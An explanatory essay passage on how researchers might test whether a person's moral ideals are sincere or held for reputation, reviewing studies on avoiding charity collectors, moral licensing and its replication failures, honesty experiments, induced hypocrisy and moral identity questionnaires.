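Anna may simply dislike being pressed. Thirteen percent of households used the same box to avoid an unpaid five-minute survey, about as many as used it to avoid the fundraisers, and they can't all have been trying to avoid acting on their ideals. The best way to check is to offer an exit that still does some good. In the exit game, researchers could let people leave with $9 while the other student receives the remaining dollar as an unexplained bonus. Leaving this way would cost people nothing extra, so anyone who cared about the other student and left only to avoid being judged should prefer it to the original exit.

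DellaVigna and colleagues offered a similar way out by letting households that disliked visitors give by post or online. Only one of the 7,668 did. The researchers estimated that about a third of households noticed their flyer, which makes about 1,500, and at the usual rate nearly 100 of those would have given at the door. Even if posting a cheque is a nuisance, a single donation suggests that most reluctant donors didn't care much about these two charities, though they may have cared about others.

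A limited budget could also explain why some people don't open the door, though not the exit game, where the researchers supplied the $10. In a survey in the same area, 144 people reported giving an average of $26 a year to door-to-door collectors, $115 by post and $295 through other channels such as employers and friends, with amounts capped at $1,000 per channel. Anna may already have given what she can afford. Researchers could track total giving for several months among households with and without a warning. People protecting a budget should give the $10 elsewhere, while people who only wanted to escape the collector should keep it.

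Anna could also be managing a temptation. Perhaps she gives to anyone who smiles at her and regrets it, because she has picked out a charity that would use the money better. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that if people like giving face to face but not when they read a flyer, their estimates describe people's preferences when they read the flyer. To test whether this explains Anna's choice, researchers could offer her a standing order to her chosen charity, for the same amount, when she ticks the box. She should welcome the offer if she is saving her money for that charity, but will probably decline if she wants to keep it for herself.

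Avoiding information can even help people to be good. According to Grossman and Hua, some participants choose not to see payoffs so that they won't be tempted away from the generous option, although this is rare and often disappears with small changes to the experiment. Anna will find it easier to be generous if she doesn't know how much it would cost her, but easier to be selfish if she doesn't know how her choice affects someone else.

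### Using the test

For Anna, the test could go like this:

1. Before she hears about any exit, ask her what generosity requires in the situation. Some of the students in the exit game said afterwards that keeping all $10 was what one ought to do, so keeping it wasn't a failure by their own standards.
2. Offer her a private exit at a small cost, and make her choose actively between leaving and staying.
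3. On another occasion, offer an exit that still does some good, such as the unexplained bonus or the standing order.
4. Give her the same chance to avoid something unrelated to generosity, such as a survey.
5. Find out what else she gives, including anything she gives anonymously.

She seems to hold her ideal for the sake of her reputation if she pays to leave, turns down the exit that does some good, makes no effort to avoid the survey, and gives nothing elsewhere. Any one of these alone is weak evidence.

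The test result is probably misleading if she avoids the survey as eagerly as she avoids the fundraiser, if she never noticed the warning, or if her choice flips when the researchers change the default. It can also be misleading if the exit isn't quiet enough. The fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours can see a ticked box on the front door, so someone who cares a lot about her reputation might leave it blank and donate.

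Staying doesn't prove she is sincere, either, because 15 of the 61 dividers in the exit game turned down the $9, stayed, and kept all $10.

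## Testing what people do after a good deed

Suppose Anna does stop for the charity collector and gives him $10 while a friend watches. An hour later she walks past a second collector, whom the first gift may have made easier to ignore. Psychologists call it *moral licensing* when people behave worse after a good deed because the deed seems to have earned or excused the worse behavior.

The licensing effect has turned out to be much weaker than the early experiments suggested, and it may appear only when other people are watching. If it were reliable, it might offer a test of sincerity, because someone who wants to help people still has a reason to help after she has proved her generosity, whereas someone who only wanted to prove it can stop.

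### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways in which a good deed could license a bad one. On the *moral credits* account, good deeds are like deposits in a bank. Anna knows that ignoring the second collector is a little mean, but she feels that her first gift makes up for it. On the *moral credentials* account, the first gift changes how she and her friend interpret the refusal. Anna has just shown that she is generous, so they can both put the refusal down to her being in a hurry.

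Credentials should therefore help most when an act is open to more than one interpretation. They would do little for Anna if she stole from the collector's tin, whereas credits could in principle offset even that. Either mechanism could work through her friend's opinion of her or through her opinion of herself.

### Monin and Miller's experiments

In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) tested the idea of credentials on Princeton students. In the first of three experiments, some students judged whether five sexist statements about "most women" were right or wrong, such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. On average, the first group rejected 4.15 of the five statements and the second group rejected 2.49. A third group saw no statements.

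All 200 students then imagined running a small cement company and hiring someone to negotiate with foremen and building contractors. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured men. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for the "some women" group and 4.6 for those who saw no statements. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups, possibly because the statements had annoyed them. Another 39 men read the statements but rated only how ambiguous they were. This had no effect, so reading sexist remarks doesn't seem to explain the result.

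In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether that person was a white man, a white woman or a Black man. The students then answered either the cement question or a similar one about hiring for a rural police force, where a Black officer had quit over hostile treatment. Students whose best applicant was a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white person for the second job, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4 for those whose best applicant was a white man.

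The third experiment tested whether credentials work only when the same person sees both choices. Some students made both choices for the same experimenter. For others, a second experimenter brought the police question, and the students believed that he wouldn't see their first answer. Students with credentials averaged 4.9 with one experimenter and 4.8 with two, compared with 4.2 for students without credentials. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves.

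Thirty students are far too few to support that conclusion. With about ten people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed even a large effect of the audience.

It is also unclear whether the students did anything wrong. The workplaces in the scenarios were hostile to anyone but white men, which gave the students a respectable reason to prefer one. Someone who sincerely opposes racism might not want to send a Black recruit into a racist unit. Monin and Miller describe credentials as making people more comfortable answering honestly, rather than more eager to discriminate. The students look worse because they needed so little to feel safe, since hiring the best applicant, who happens to be Black, is little evidence of being free of prejudice.

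### Describing oneself as kind

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, proposed that people balance their sense of moral worth against the sacrifices involved in doing good. When they feel good about themselves, they feel less need to do good, and when they feel bad, they try to make up for it, a response psychologists call *moral cleansing*.

*Our moral thermostat* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment that tested this. Researchers told 46 students that the study was about handwriting. Each student copied nine words that were positive ("caring", "generous"), negative ("greedy", "selfish") or neutral ("book", "keys"), and then used them in a story about themselves. Later the researchers asked the students if they would like to donate to charity. Students offered an average of $1.07 after positive words, $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after negative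 words.

In a second experiment, with 39 students, the words affected donations only when students wrote about themselves rather than someone else. In a third, 46 students imagined managing a factory whose owners had agreed with other firms to run costly pollution filters 60% of the time. The students chose to run the filters 56% of the time after positive words, 67% after neutral words and 73% after negative words.

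The fivefold difference in donations compares positive words with negative ones, so it mixes licensing with cleansing. The effect of licensing alone is the gap between $1.07 and $2.71. Researchers usually express such gaps as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For licensing, d = 0.62. If we picked one student at random from each of these two groups, the one who had written positive words would be less generous about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the words made no difference.

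But each group had only 14 to 17 students. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.11 to 1.35. This interval and the one for the factory experiment both include zero, so neither comparison with neutral words was good evidence of licensing on its own.

### Three failed replications

Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated the donation experiment with 105 Dutch students, the factory experiment with 150 more, and both together with 940 Americans online. They chose each sample size to give 95% *power*, or a 95% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as expected. They expected an effect as large as the original among the students and a smaller effect of 0.26 in the online sample.

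None of the three found licensing. Combining these results with the two original experiments gave d = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35. In the online sample, people who wrote negative words donated more than the others but didn't run the filters more.

The writing task may partly explain the failed replications. Between 44% and 56% of participants in each replication broke the instructions, for instance by writing about somebody else or by writing that they were *not* very caring. The researchers still found no licensing when they reanalysed only the people who had followed the instructions. Writing a story with the word "generous" in it also differs greatly from giving $10 to a collector, so the failure is better evidence about the writing task than about what Anna does after a real gift.

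### How large is the effect on average?

A *meta-analysis* combines many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the larger ones. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. If we picked one person at random from those who had done a good deed and one from those who had not, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time.

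An average study in that collection had about 81 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, the study would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Yet a great many studies in the literature found an effect, and the published studies reported larger effects than the unpublished ones. Both facts suggest *publication bias*, in which positive results are more likely to be published than null results.

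Publication bias can make an effect appear to exist when it doesn't. With 40 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published study of that size will report an effect at least that large, even if the true effect is zero. Large studies can detect smaller effects, so they exaggerate less. A pattern of smaller studies reporting bigger effects is therefore a sign of publication bias.

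Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this bias in two ways, using a slightly larger collection of studies. They first removed duplicates and fixed errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that earlier researchers had recorded as more than 3. The average effect was then 0.27, before either correction for bias.

One correction, called PET-PEESE, plots each study's effect against its margin of error and fits a line to estimate the effect in a study with no error. It gave −0.05, which is essentially zero. The other, a selection model, estimates how likely null results are to be published, along with the average effect and how much the effect varies between studies. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. The true average is probably between no effect and a small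 one.

Large replications of Monin and Miller's work have had similar results. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories run the same experiment, repeated the test with sexist statements on 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 people. The effect was close to zero for questions about ethnicity. For questions about gender, it was 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations in the opposite direction, so people who had been able to hire a woman were less inclined to say the next job suited a man.

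All these averages depend on which studies count as tests of licensing. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that the earlier meta-analyses included only studies in which the researchers had predicted licensing. Those meta-analyses left out experiments with the same design in which the researchers had predicted that one good deed would lead to another. Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds, giving 217 effects from 31,242 participants.

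They found reliable licensing when the second behaviour was something bad, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25 (*Hedges' g*, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for small samples). They found no reliable licensing when the second behaviour was something good that people could do less of, such as giving to charity. This fits poorly with the credits account, under which Anna should be able to use her credit to skip a gift as easily as to tell a lie. It also means the average result offers little support for the idea that Anna's first $10 caused her to ignore the second collector.

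### Replicating studies at random

Replicators usually pick famous experiments, which may be unusually weak or unusually strong. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, an audit presented as a set of slides, avoided this by drawing studies at random from about 110 that could be run online. They fixed their methods in advance and used samples two and a half times the size of the originals. This is what they found for 25 findings:

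| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (one good deed led to more good behaviour) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Even the 8% is on the high side, because one of the two findings it counts was only marginally significant. The original studies had too few participants to be reliable. If the true effects were the size the replications found, the typical original study had about an 11% chance of detecting its effect.

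The audit is the best evidence that the published record as a whole exaggerates licensing. Its main limitation is that every replication took place online, where participants usually sit alone at a screen. If licensing depends on other people, online studies are poorly suited to detecting it.

### Does licensing need an audience?

In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined whether being watched changes how far a good deed licenses people to behave worse afterwards. If people feel licensed because they have proved their goodness to themselves, an audience shouldn't matter much, but if they feel licensed because they have proved it to others, the effect should shrink or vanish in private.

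Two coders sorted the experiments by how much participants were observed. "Unobserved" participants were alone or online. "Partly observed" participants shared a room with others who weren't looking at their answers. "Observed" participants answered the experimenter directly or knew that someone would see what they did.

The researchers then corrected for publication bias by combining 36 statistical models with different assumptions about whether the effect was real, how much it varied and how bias worked. They gave more weight to models that fitted the data better. The method also produces a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. A factor of 9 favours an effect, 1 favours neither, and one-ninth favours no effect.

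| Who could see | Effect before correction (g) | Effect after correction (g) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| Others nearby | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| Someone watching | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for unobserved participants, an effect size of −0.01 and a Bayes factor of 0.11. The effect size is practically the same, but a Bayes factor of 0.11 is moderate evidence against licensing in private on the researchers' scale, while 0.36 is only weak evidence.

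The result for observed participants is less certain than it looks. It comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect, and publication bias distorts small studies most. The corrected estimate of 0.51 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.79. When the researchers varied the starting assumptions of their models, the Bayes factor ranged from 0.73, which slightly favours no effect, to 18.88.

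The comparison is also between different experiments, so something other than the audience might explain it. Rotella and colleagues checked two obvious alternatives, whether the study took place online and whether it was published, and found that being watched still mattered. They could not check every other difference between the experiments. They argue that the move to online research has hidden a real social effect, but the failed replications could also mean that small early studies overestimated the effect and large later ones were accurate.

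A direct experiment could settle this. Researchers would randomly assign people to do either a good deed or a neutral task, and to act either in private or in front of someone. If the licensing effect is about 0.5 standard deviations in public and zero in private, roughly 500 people in four equal groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Monin and Miller's third experiment was the closest attempt, and its results suggested that self-image was the explanation, but it had only 30 participants, too few to outweigh even a shaky meta-analysis.

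Rotella and colleagues also found that licensing was no stronger when the second act was ambiguous, although the credentials account predicts that it should be. The coders may have seen ambiguity where participants didn't, but for now the evidence doesn't favor either account by much.

### Managing a reputation, or relaxing once trusted

If licensing does need an audience, the obvious explanation is that people do good to build a reputation and then rely on it. Rotella and colleagues suggest that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so people can do a little less good without losing it, though they don't claim that anyone plans this.

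In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they were not racist. This looks like reputation management, though an innocent person who fears a false accusation has the same reason to prepare a defence. Smith thought that even very steady people fear false accusations.

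People may ease off after a good deed because they were trying too hard before. Monin and Miller describe a 1971 study of upscale restaurants that required men to wear a tie. When the man wore a turtleneck instead, staff were nearly twice as likely to seat the couple if they were Black. The dress code gave staff a good reason to turn every such couple away, but they seem to have worried that refusing a Black couple would look like prejudice. A head waiter who had already shown he wasn't prejudiced might have applied the rule to everyone. In an experiment, that would count as licensing, even though he would only be treating couples more equally.

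The same thing can happen with generosity. Suppose Anna starts a new job and thinks $20 is the right amount to give to an office collection. Nobody knows her yet, so she gives $30 to be safe, then $20 once her colleagues trust her. Ben, who is also new, would rather give nothing, but he gives $10 until his colleagues trust him and then stops. Both reduce their giving by $10, so an experiment would show the same licensing effect in each.

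In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the drop reflects only the part of a gift that comes from wanting to look good. It shows that Anna and Ben both cared about their image, which we could have guessed. They differ in how much they still give afterwards, which researchers leave out when they report only the size of the drop.

Finding licensing in private would have been more informative, because it would suggest that a good opinion of oneself is enough to make people do less good afterward. The corrected average gives little sign of this, but an average near zero could also occur if half of people did less after a good deed and the other half did more by a similar amount. The true effect also seems to vary considerably between the unobserved experiments.

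### Why consistency proves no more

Anna might seem sincere if she also gives to the second collector. Ferguson and colleagues did find reliable consistency in one kind of experiment, called *foot-in-the-door*, where researchers make a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Across such studies, agreeing to a small good deed increased later helpfulness by 0.44 standard deviations, a larger effect than most estimates of licensing.

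Anna may give twice because she cares about the cause, or because refusing the second time would spoil the impression she has just made. Blanken and colleagues note that in the classic theories, people want both to be consistent and to appear consistent. People also think badly of hypocrites. Concern for her reputation can therefore lead Anna to stop giving once it is secure, or to keep giving while it is still at risk.

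She might also give again because her first gift has convinced her that she is a generous person. Both the self-signalling models and *self-perception theory*, which holds that people infer their attitudes from what they do, predict this. Her new belief could be the start of a sincere ideal, or she could be giving to maintain her self-image, in which case a flattering story about herself might have satisfied her just as well.

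In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2016) reviewed when a good deed leads people to do more good and when it leads them to do less. They concluded that people tend to stay consistent when they connect the deed with their values, and to license themselves to do less when they think concretely about what they have done. Someone who thinks "I care about hunger" after donating should therefore give again, while someone who thinks "I gave $10" should feel free to stop for a while. The evidence for this idea is mixed. One of its sources was an experiment in which recalling a recent good deed led to smaller donations than recalling a bad one. When Rotella and Barclay repeated the experiment in 2020, people who recalled a good deed gave more.

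### What one lapse can show

Licensing is a claim about cause and effect, and with one person we never see what would have happened without the good deed. Anna might have ignored the second collector anyway.

Suppose a lapse means behaving worse than the typical person who has done no good deed beforehand. By definition, 50% of people lapse without a good deed. On the most favourable estimate, the corrected 0.51 for people who are being watched, about 70% lapse after one. If the deed makes nobody behave better, 50 of every 70 people who lapse after it would have lapsed anyway, so the chance that the deed explains Anna's lapse is about 28%. On the uncorrected estimate for people acting in private, 0.13, the chance is about 9%.

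Some lapses follow good deeds for statistical reasons. If the amount Anna gives varies from week to week, she will usually give less in the week after her best one, even if one week's giving doesn't affect the next. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who does the good deed. Anna's friends can't do this, and they are most likely to notice a lapse when it follows something impressive.

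A limited budget could explain her lapse, just as it could explain why she avoids a fundraiser. But it can't explain why she would cheat at a game or insult a colleague after giving, so such a lapse is somewhat more revealing.

Researchers can learn more from a lapse after a good deed when they know who saw the deed. To test Anna, they could compare how much she gives among strangers who don't know about her earlier gift, among friends who know about it and trust her, and when nobody can see. If she gives $30 among the strangers and $20 in each of the other cases, she gave extra to impress the strangers but means what she says. If she gives $30 among the strangers and nothing otherwise, she was giving for the sake of her reputation. If she gives less after a gift that she made in secret and could easily afford to repeat, her friends' opinion can't be the reason, though her own opinion of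 herself might be.

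## Looking for ideals that hold without an audience

Most of the tests so far were designed to detect people who drop an ideal when it suits them, but many participants kept to theirs, including about six in ten of those who lost the toss in the larger coin experiments. We would need to know why they kept to their ideals before calling all of them sincere.

### How much people give up to tell the truth

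Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experiments in which people privately saw a random outcome, such as a die roll, and reported it for money. More than 44,000 people in 47 countries took part. As with Batson's coin, the researchers could detect lying only in the averages. They put every experiment on one scale:

lying score = (average claim − average honest claim) / (largest possible claim − average honest claim)

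A score of 0 means that people claimed no more than honest reports would have earned them, and 1 means that everybody claimed the maximum. The average score across the experiments was about 0.23, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With the die that pays the number of dollars rolled, except that a six pays nothing, honest reports average $2.50 and the most anyone can claim is $5. The average score would mean an average claim of about $3.09 on this die. The amount at stake ranged from a few cents to $50 and made hardly any difference.

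For a coin that pays on only one side, the score equals the share of people who cheat after getting the losing side. People in Dong's online experiments scored 37% and 39%, so they were somewhat less honest than average. For a die, we can't tell from the score how many people lied, because someone who rolls a one and claims a four has lied but taken only part of the possible gain.

The research blog Data Colada criticised another meta-analysis of dishonesty, arguing that even experiments in which people privately flip a coin and report the result differ too much to combine. This is a fair objection to treating 0.23 as a fact about human nature, since a different mix of tasks would have given a different number. Fabricated data are another worry. In 2021 the same blog exposed invented data in a well-known 2012 paper on signing honesty pledges, and the journal then retracted the paper. But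 a few bad datasets would not shift an average over 90 experiments much, and Abeler and colleagues' work on people's motives relies on their own new experiments.

### Being honest and looking honest

People might tell the truth because they dislike lying or because they dislike looking like liars. Abeler and colleagues concluded that both motives matter. In a simplified version of their model, the value to Anna of making a report is:

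value = money − L (if the report is a lie) − H × (share of liars among people who make that report)

Here L is how much lying itself bothers her, and H is how much it bothers her that others may take her for a liar.

Suppose 100 people play for a $5 prize, Anna loses, and a third of the losers lie. If ten people win, 30 losers also claim the prize, so 75% of the claims are lies. If 60 people win, about 13 losers also claim it, so about 18% of the claims are lies. Let L be $2 and H be $5. Lying is then worth 5 − 2 − (0.75 × 5) = −$0.75 to Anna when winners are rare, and about 5 − 2 − (0.18 × 5) = $2.10 when they are common. Admitting that she lost is worth nothing either way, so she lies only when winners are common.

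If Anna cared only about not lying, the number of other winners wouldn't affect her choice. But when Abeler and colleagues made winning more common, losers lied more. People also lied less when the experimenter could see the true outcome, and those who still lied rarely told a modest lie. A modest lie is more plausible, but that doesn't help if the experimenter already knows the truth.

A wish to look honest can't explain everything either. Observers who see only the report react the same way whether it is true or false. If people cared only about money and appearances, some winners would deny having won when claiming the prize looked suspicious. Abeler and colleagues found practically nobody who lied when doing so lost them money.

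Even a private test has a kind of audience, because people protected their reputation with an experimenter who couldn't find out the truth about them. Some of the honesty in experiments like Batson's probably comes from the same concern. The rest is better evidence of sincerity, but it could reflect either a commitment to honesty or a reluctance to think of oneself as a liar. The experiments don't distinguish between these, and most researchers never asked participants whether they professed honesty as an ideal.

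### Reminding people of their own lapses

Another way to look for sincere ideals is to show people that they have broken one and see what they do. In an *induced hypocrisy* experiment, participants advocate a standard and then recall times when they failed to meet it. *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy* (Fointiat, 2008) describes the usual design, in which some participants do both steps, some do only one and some do neither. Only those who do both should feel like hypocrites.

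In 1994 the psychologist Jeff Stone and his colleagues ran an experiment with 72 sexually active students. Some recorded a speech urging younger students to use condoms, some listed the occasions when they had not used one themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All the students could then spend some of their payment on condoms. Of the 18 who had done both, 15 bought some, compared with nine of the 18 who had only listed their lapses, six of the 18 who had only given the speech, and eight of the 18 who had done neither.

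This looks like evidence of sincerity, because the students spent their own money on something their speech had recommended. Eitel and Friend (1999), in *Reducing Denial and Sexual Risk Behaviors in College Students*, used a procedure modelled on Stone's. To protect privacy, the experimenter left the room while students took as many condoms as they liked at ten cents each and made their own change from a bowl. But the benefits that Eitel and Friend emphasise are less denial of risk, stronger intentions and less risky sex two months later, all self-reported. In Stone's own follow-up, after three months, the students who had done both steps reported only slightly more condom use than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

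In *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992) measured behaviour directly with 80 women at a campus swimming pool. Some women answered questions that reminded them how they wasted water, some signed a poster urging others to take shorter showers, and some did both. An observer posing as another swimmer then timed their showers. Women who had done both took about 220 seconds, compared with about 300 for those who had done neither. Neither step alone made a reliable difference. The women didn't know anyone was timing them, but they weren't alone in the shower room.

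Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, pooled 38 studies and found that the procedure increases people's intentions to follow the standard and changes their behaviour to match it more closely. They also found signs that recalling one's lapses may be enough without advocating the standard, which would be awkward for the theory, since people who haven't advocated a standard are not obviously hypocrites.

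Only a minority of the studies measured behaviour, and intentions tend to change more than behaviour does. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change*, a meta-analysis of 47 experiments, found that treatments which shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations shifted behaviour by only 0.36. Questions can also change behaviour without any hypocrisy. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, which covered 116 tests, Wood, Conner and colleagues found that asking people whether they intended or expected to do something increased how much they did it by 0.24 standard deviations. The fairest comparison is therefore with people who did only one of the two steps. In Stone's study, 15 of the 18 people who did both steps were buyers, compared with nine and six in the two groups of 18 that did only one.

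### The ideal, or relief from discomfort?

Stone thinks people change so that they can see themselves as honest and sincere again. In Medical Xpress' *Researcher Finds Teaching Moments in Hypocrisy* (2008), he adds that the reminder should be private and is not meant to humiliate anyone. His explanation comes from *cognitive dissonance* theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts and actions conflict and try to remove the conflict. If that is right, the students may have bought condoms mainly to stop feeling bad.

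Some evidence supports this. Carrie Fried and Elliot Aronson reported in 1995 that the procedure had less effect when people could blame their unease on the room they were sitting in. But Priolo and colleagues found the evidence on discomfort inconclusive across studies. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a standard test of dissonance theory, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people will change their minds more if they feel free to refuse, but the researchers found no such difference across 39 laboratories and nearly 4,900 participants. Induced hypocrisy is a different procedure and may still work, but it has not been tested on that scale.

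Even if discomfort does drive the change, the ideal may still be sincere. Anna ought to feel bad about neglecting something she cares about. Her sincerity depends on which remedies would satisfy her. If she only wants to feel decent again, she can do any good deed, or decide that the standard was too strict.

In 1997, Stone and his colleagues made students feel hypocritical about condom use, then gave some of them only the chance to donate to a project for homeless people. More than four in five donated. When other students could either donate or buy condoms, about three-quarters bought condoms and only about one in eight donated. An unrelated good deed was apparently an acceptable way to restore their self-image, but most students preferred to address the hypocrisy directly. We would expect that preference if their ideal were sincere, but students worried about looking like hypocrites would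 also find buying condoms a better way to show they weren't.

A more serious doubt is whose ideal it was. Fointiat points out that early papers described the speeches as matching what participants personally believed, while later ones described them as matching what society approves. In Fointiat's own experiment, French students could volunteer to hand out road-safety flyers:

| What the students did first | Share who volunteered |
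|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| Wrote an essay for obeying the rules of the road | 25% |
| Wrote the essay, then listed their own lapses | 33% |
| Argued for the rules in a group, then listed their own lapses | 63% |

With about 24 students in each group, the gap between 25% and 33% is two people. The large jump came when students had heard their peers endorse the standard aloud. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* reports five experiments with 774 people, in which the effect was stronger among those with stronger beliefs about the social norm. In Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues' *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, students read invented survey results about how their fellow students treated people of foreign origin, what their fellow students thought was right, or both. They then recalled their own lapses,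 without having advocated anything. Those who read both kinds of result offered more time to an anti-discrimination group than those who read only one, and excluded a Black player less in a computer ball game.

A made-up survey probably cannot reveal an ideal that people would hold if nobody ever knew. As Smith saw, other people's opinions can be evidence about what is right, so the students may have been learning rather than performing. Still, these experiments give clearer evidence that people want to bring their conduct closer to an approved standard than that they hold the standard themselves. A better test would use something that Anna cares about but her friends find silly, such as never killing insects. If recalling her lapses changed how she treated insects in private, social approval would be a poor explanation.

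### Asking people how much morality matters to them

Psychologists have also tried to measure the difference between private and public ideals with a questionnaire. In Karl Aquino and Americus Reed's 2002 moral identity scale, a version of which Dong and colleagues used, people picture someone with nine traits, including caring, fair, generous and honest. Five questions measure *internalization*, or how important these traits are to the person's sense of self. One is whether being such a person is "an important part of who I am". Another five measure *symbolization*, or how much the person shows the traits through things like clothes, hobbies, reading and membership of organisations.

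If people answered accurately, those with a sincere ideal would score high on internalization, and those with a purely reputational one would score high on symbolization but not internalization. In one of Aquino and Reed's original studies, internalization predicted whether teenagers gave to a food drive, but symbolization did not. Karen Winterich and colleagues reported in 2013 that recognition made people more helpful mainly if they scored high on symbolization and low on internalization, while people high on internalization helped with or without recognition. This pattern is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of modest experiments.

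Overall, moral identity is only weakly linked to moral behaviour. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer's 2016 meta-analysis of 111 studies, which used various measures of moral identity, found a correlation of 0.22. If we picked two people at random, the one with the stronger moral identity would behave better about 57% of the time. The correlation was higher in studies where people also reported their own behaviour, so it was below 0.22 where somebody else measured it. Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do.

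The internalization scale is also poorly suited to detecting hypocrites. People report whether being kind and honest matters to them, and most score near the top. Anna would score high if her ideal were sincere, if she had fooled herself, or if she were lying. Symbolization has the opposite problem, because sincere people can score high on it too. Somebody who volunteers at a homeless shelter every Saturday will truthfully say that her spare time shows what she values.

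### Would people choose to be more moral?

We could ask Anna whether she would like to be kinder, instead of how much she values kindness. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young adults which traits they would be willing to improve with a hypothetical drug. Only 9% would have taken one for kindness and 13% for empathy. Sun and Goodwin also found that people want to change their moral traits less than their other traits.

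People who don't want to become more moral may still want to be good, despite the obvious cynical reading, because wanting to change depends on both how good someone wants to be and how good she thinks she already is. On a ten-point scale of honesty, Anna might aim for nine and believe she is at nine, while Ben aims for five and believes he is at five. Both would say they want no change, even though Anna's ideal is much more demanding than Ben's.

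Most people seem to think they are at nine. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues reported in 2014 that prisoners in England rated themselves as more moral, kinder and more honest than the average member of the public. The one exception was obeying the law, on which they rated themselves about average. If prisoners are this satisfied with their own morality, it is not surprising that other people have little desire to improve theirs, and this is weak evidence of whether they value morality.

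Satisfaction probably isn't the whole explanation, since Sun and Goodwin's result held after they controlled for people's self-ratings. They also found that people generally wanted to change most where they rated themselves worst, but that this link was weaker for moral traits. Someone who admits to being rather dishonest is therefore less eager to change than someone who admits to being disorganised. That fits Schwitzgebel's idea that people aim to be about as good as their peers. It also fits the possibility that people hold a moral ideal sincerely but care more about having an easier life.

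In the drug survey, Riis and colleagues found that people were most reluctant to alter traits they considered fundamental to who they are, and kindness and empathy ranked high among these. So people may also refuse a kindness pill because their kindness matters to them and they want it to be their own. To learn whether Anna is content or indifferent, we would have to show her convincing evidence that she is less generous than she thinks, and then ask again.

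### Marks of a sincere ideal

A sacrifice that nobody sees is the best single sign that an ideal is sincere. People in the lying experiments made such a sacrifice when they reported a bad roll, and Anna would make one by giving $2,000 anonymously. She can fake this by letting the secret slip a month later, or by giving through a friend who is sure to talk. Even a gift that stays secret may leave her with a flattering view of herself. The absence of hidden sacrifices is easier to misread. Anna may give openly because her example encourages others, or she may have so little that giving $40 could be a greater sacrifice for her than giving $2,000 would be for her employer.

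Effort to change is most informative when it makes it harder to back out. If Anna sets up a standing order to give on payday, she will give even in weeks when she doesn't feel like it. Announcing a resolution to her friends takes much less effort and earns her some of the credit immediately. In a 2019 study, Nathan Hudson and colleagues spent 15 weeks following students who were trying to change their personalities. Students who completed more of the small tasks they had accepted changed more, but accepting tasks without doing them didn't help. It therefore helps to check whether Anna's standing order is still running a year later. However, someone who has failed repeatedly may look as if she never tried, and someone who already gives a great deal doesn't need a new plan.

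A sincere person should also accept correction, since she wants to meet the standard, not just believe that she does. Suppose a friend shows Anna that the charity she praises at parties wastes its money. She can fake a good response by thanking the friend warmly in front of everyone, because people admire those who take criticism well. Her donation next month is a better test. But the induced-hypocrisy experiments suggest that people also adjust to whatever standard others have just endorsed, so changing her donation proves little if it raises her standing. It is more impressive if better evidence leads her to move her money to an obscure charity that her friends find dull. Before we call her insincere for refusing to move it, we should find out whether she has a good answer to the evidence, and whether the friend raised it in private or humiliated her at dinner.

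## Adjusting the tests for culture

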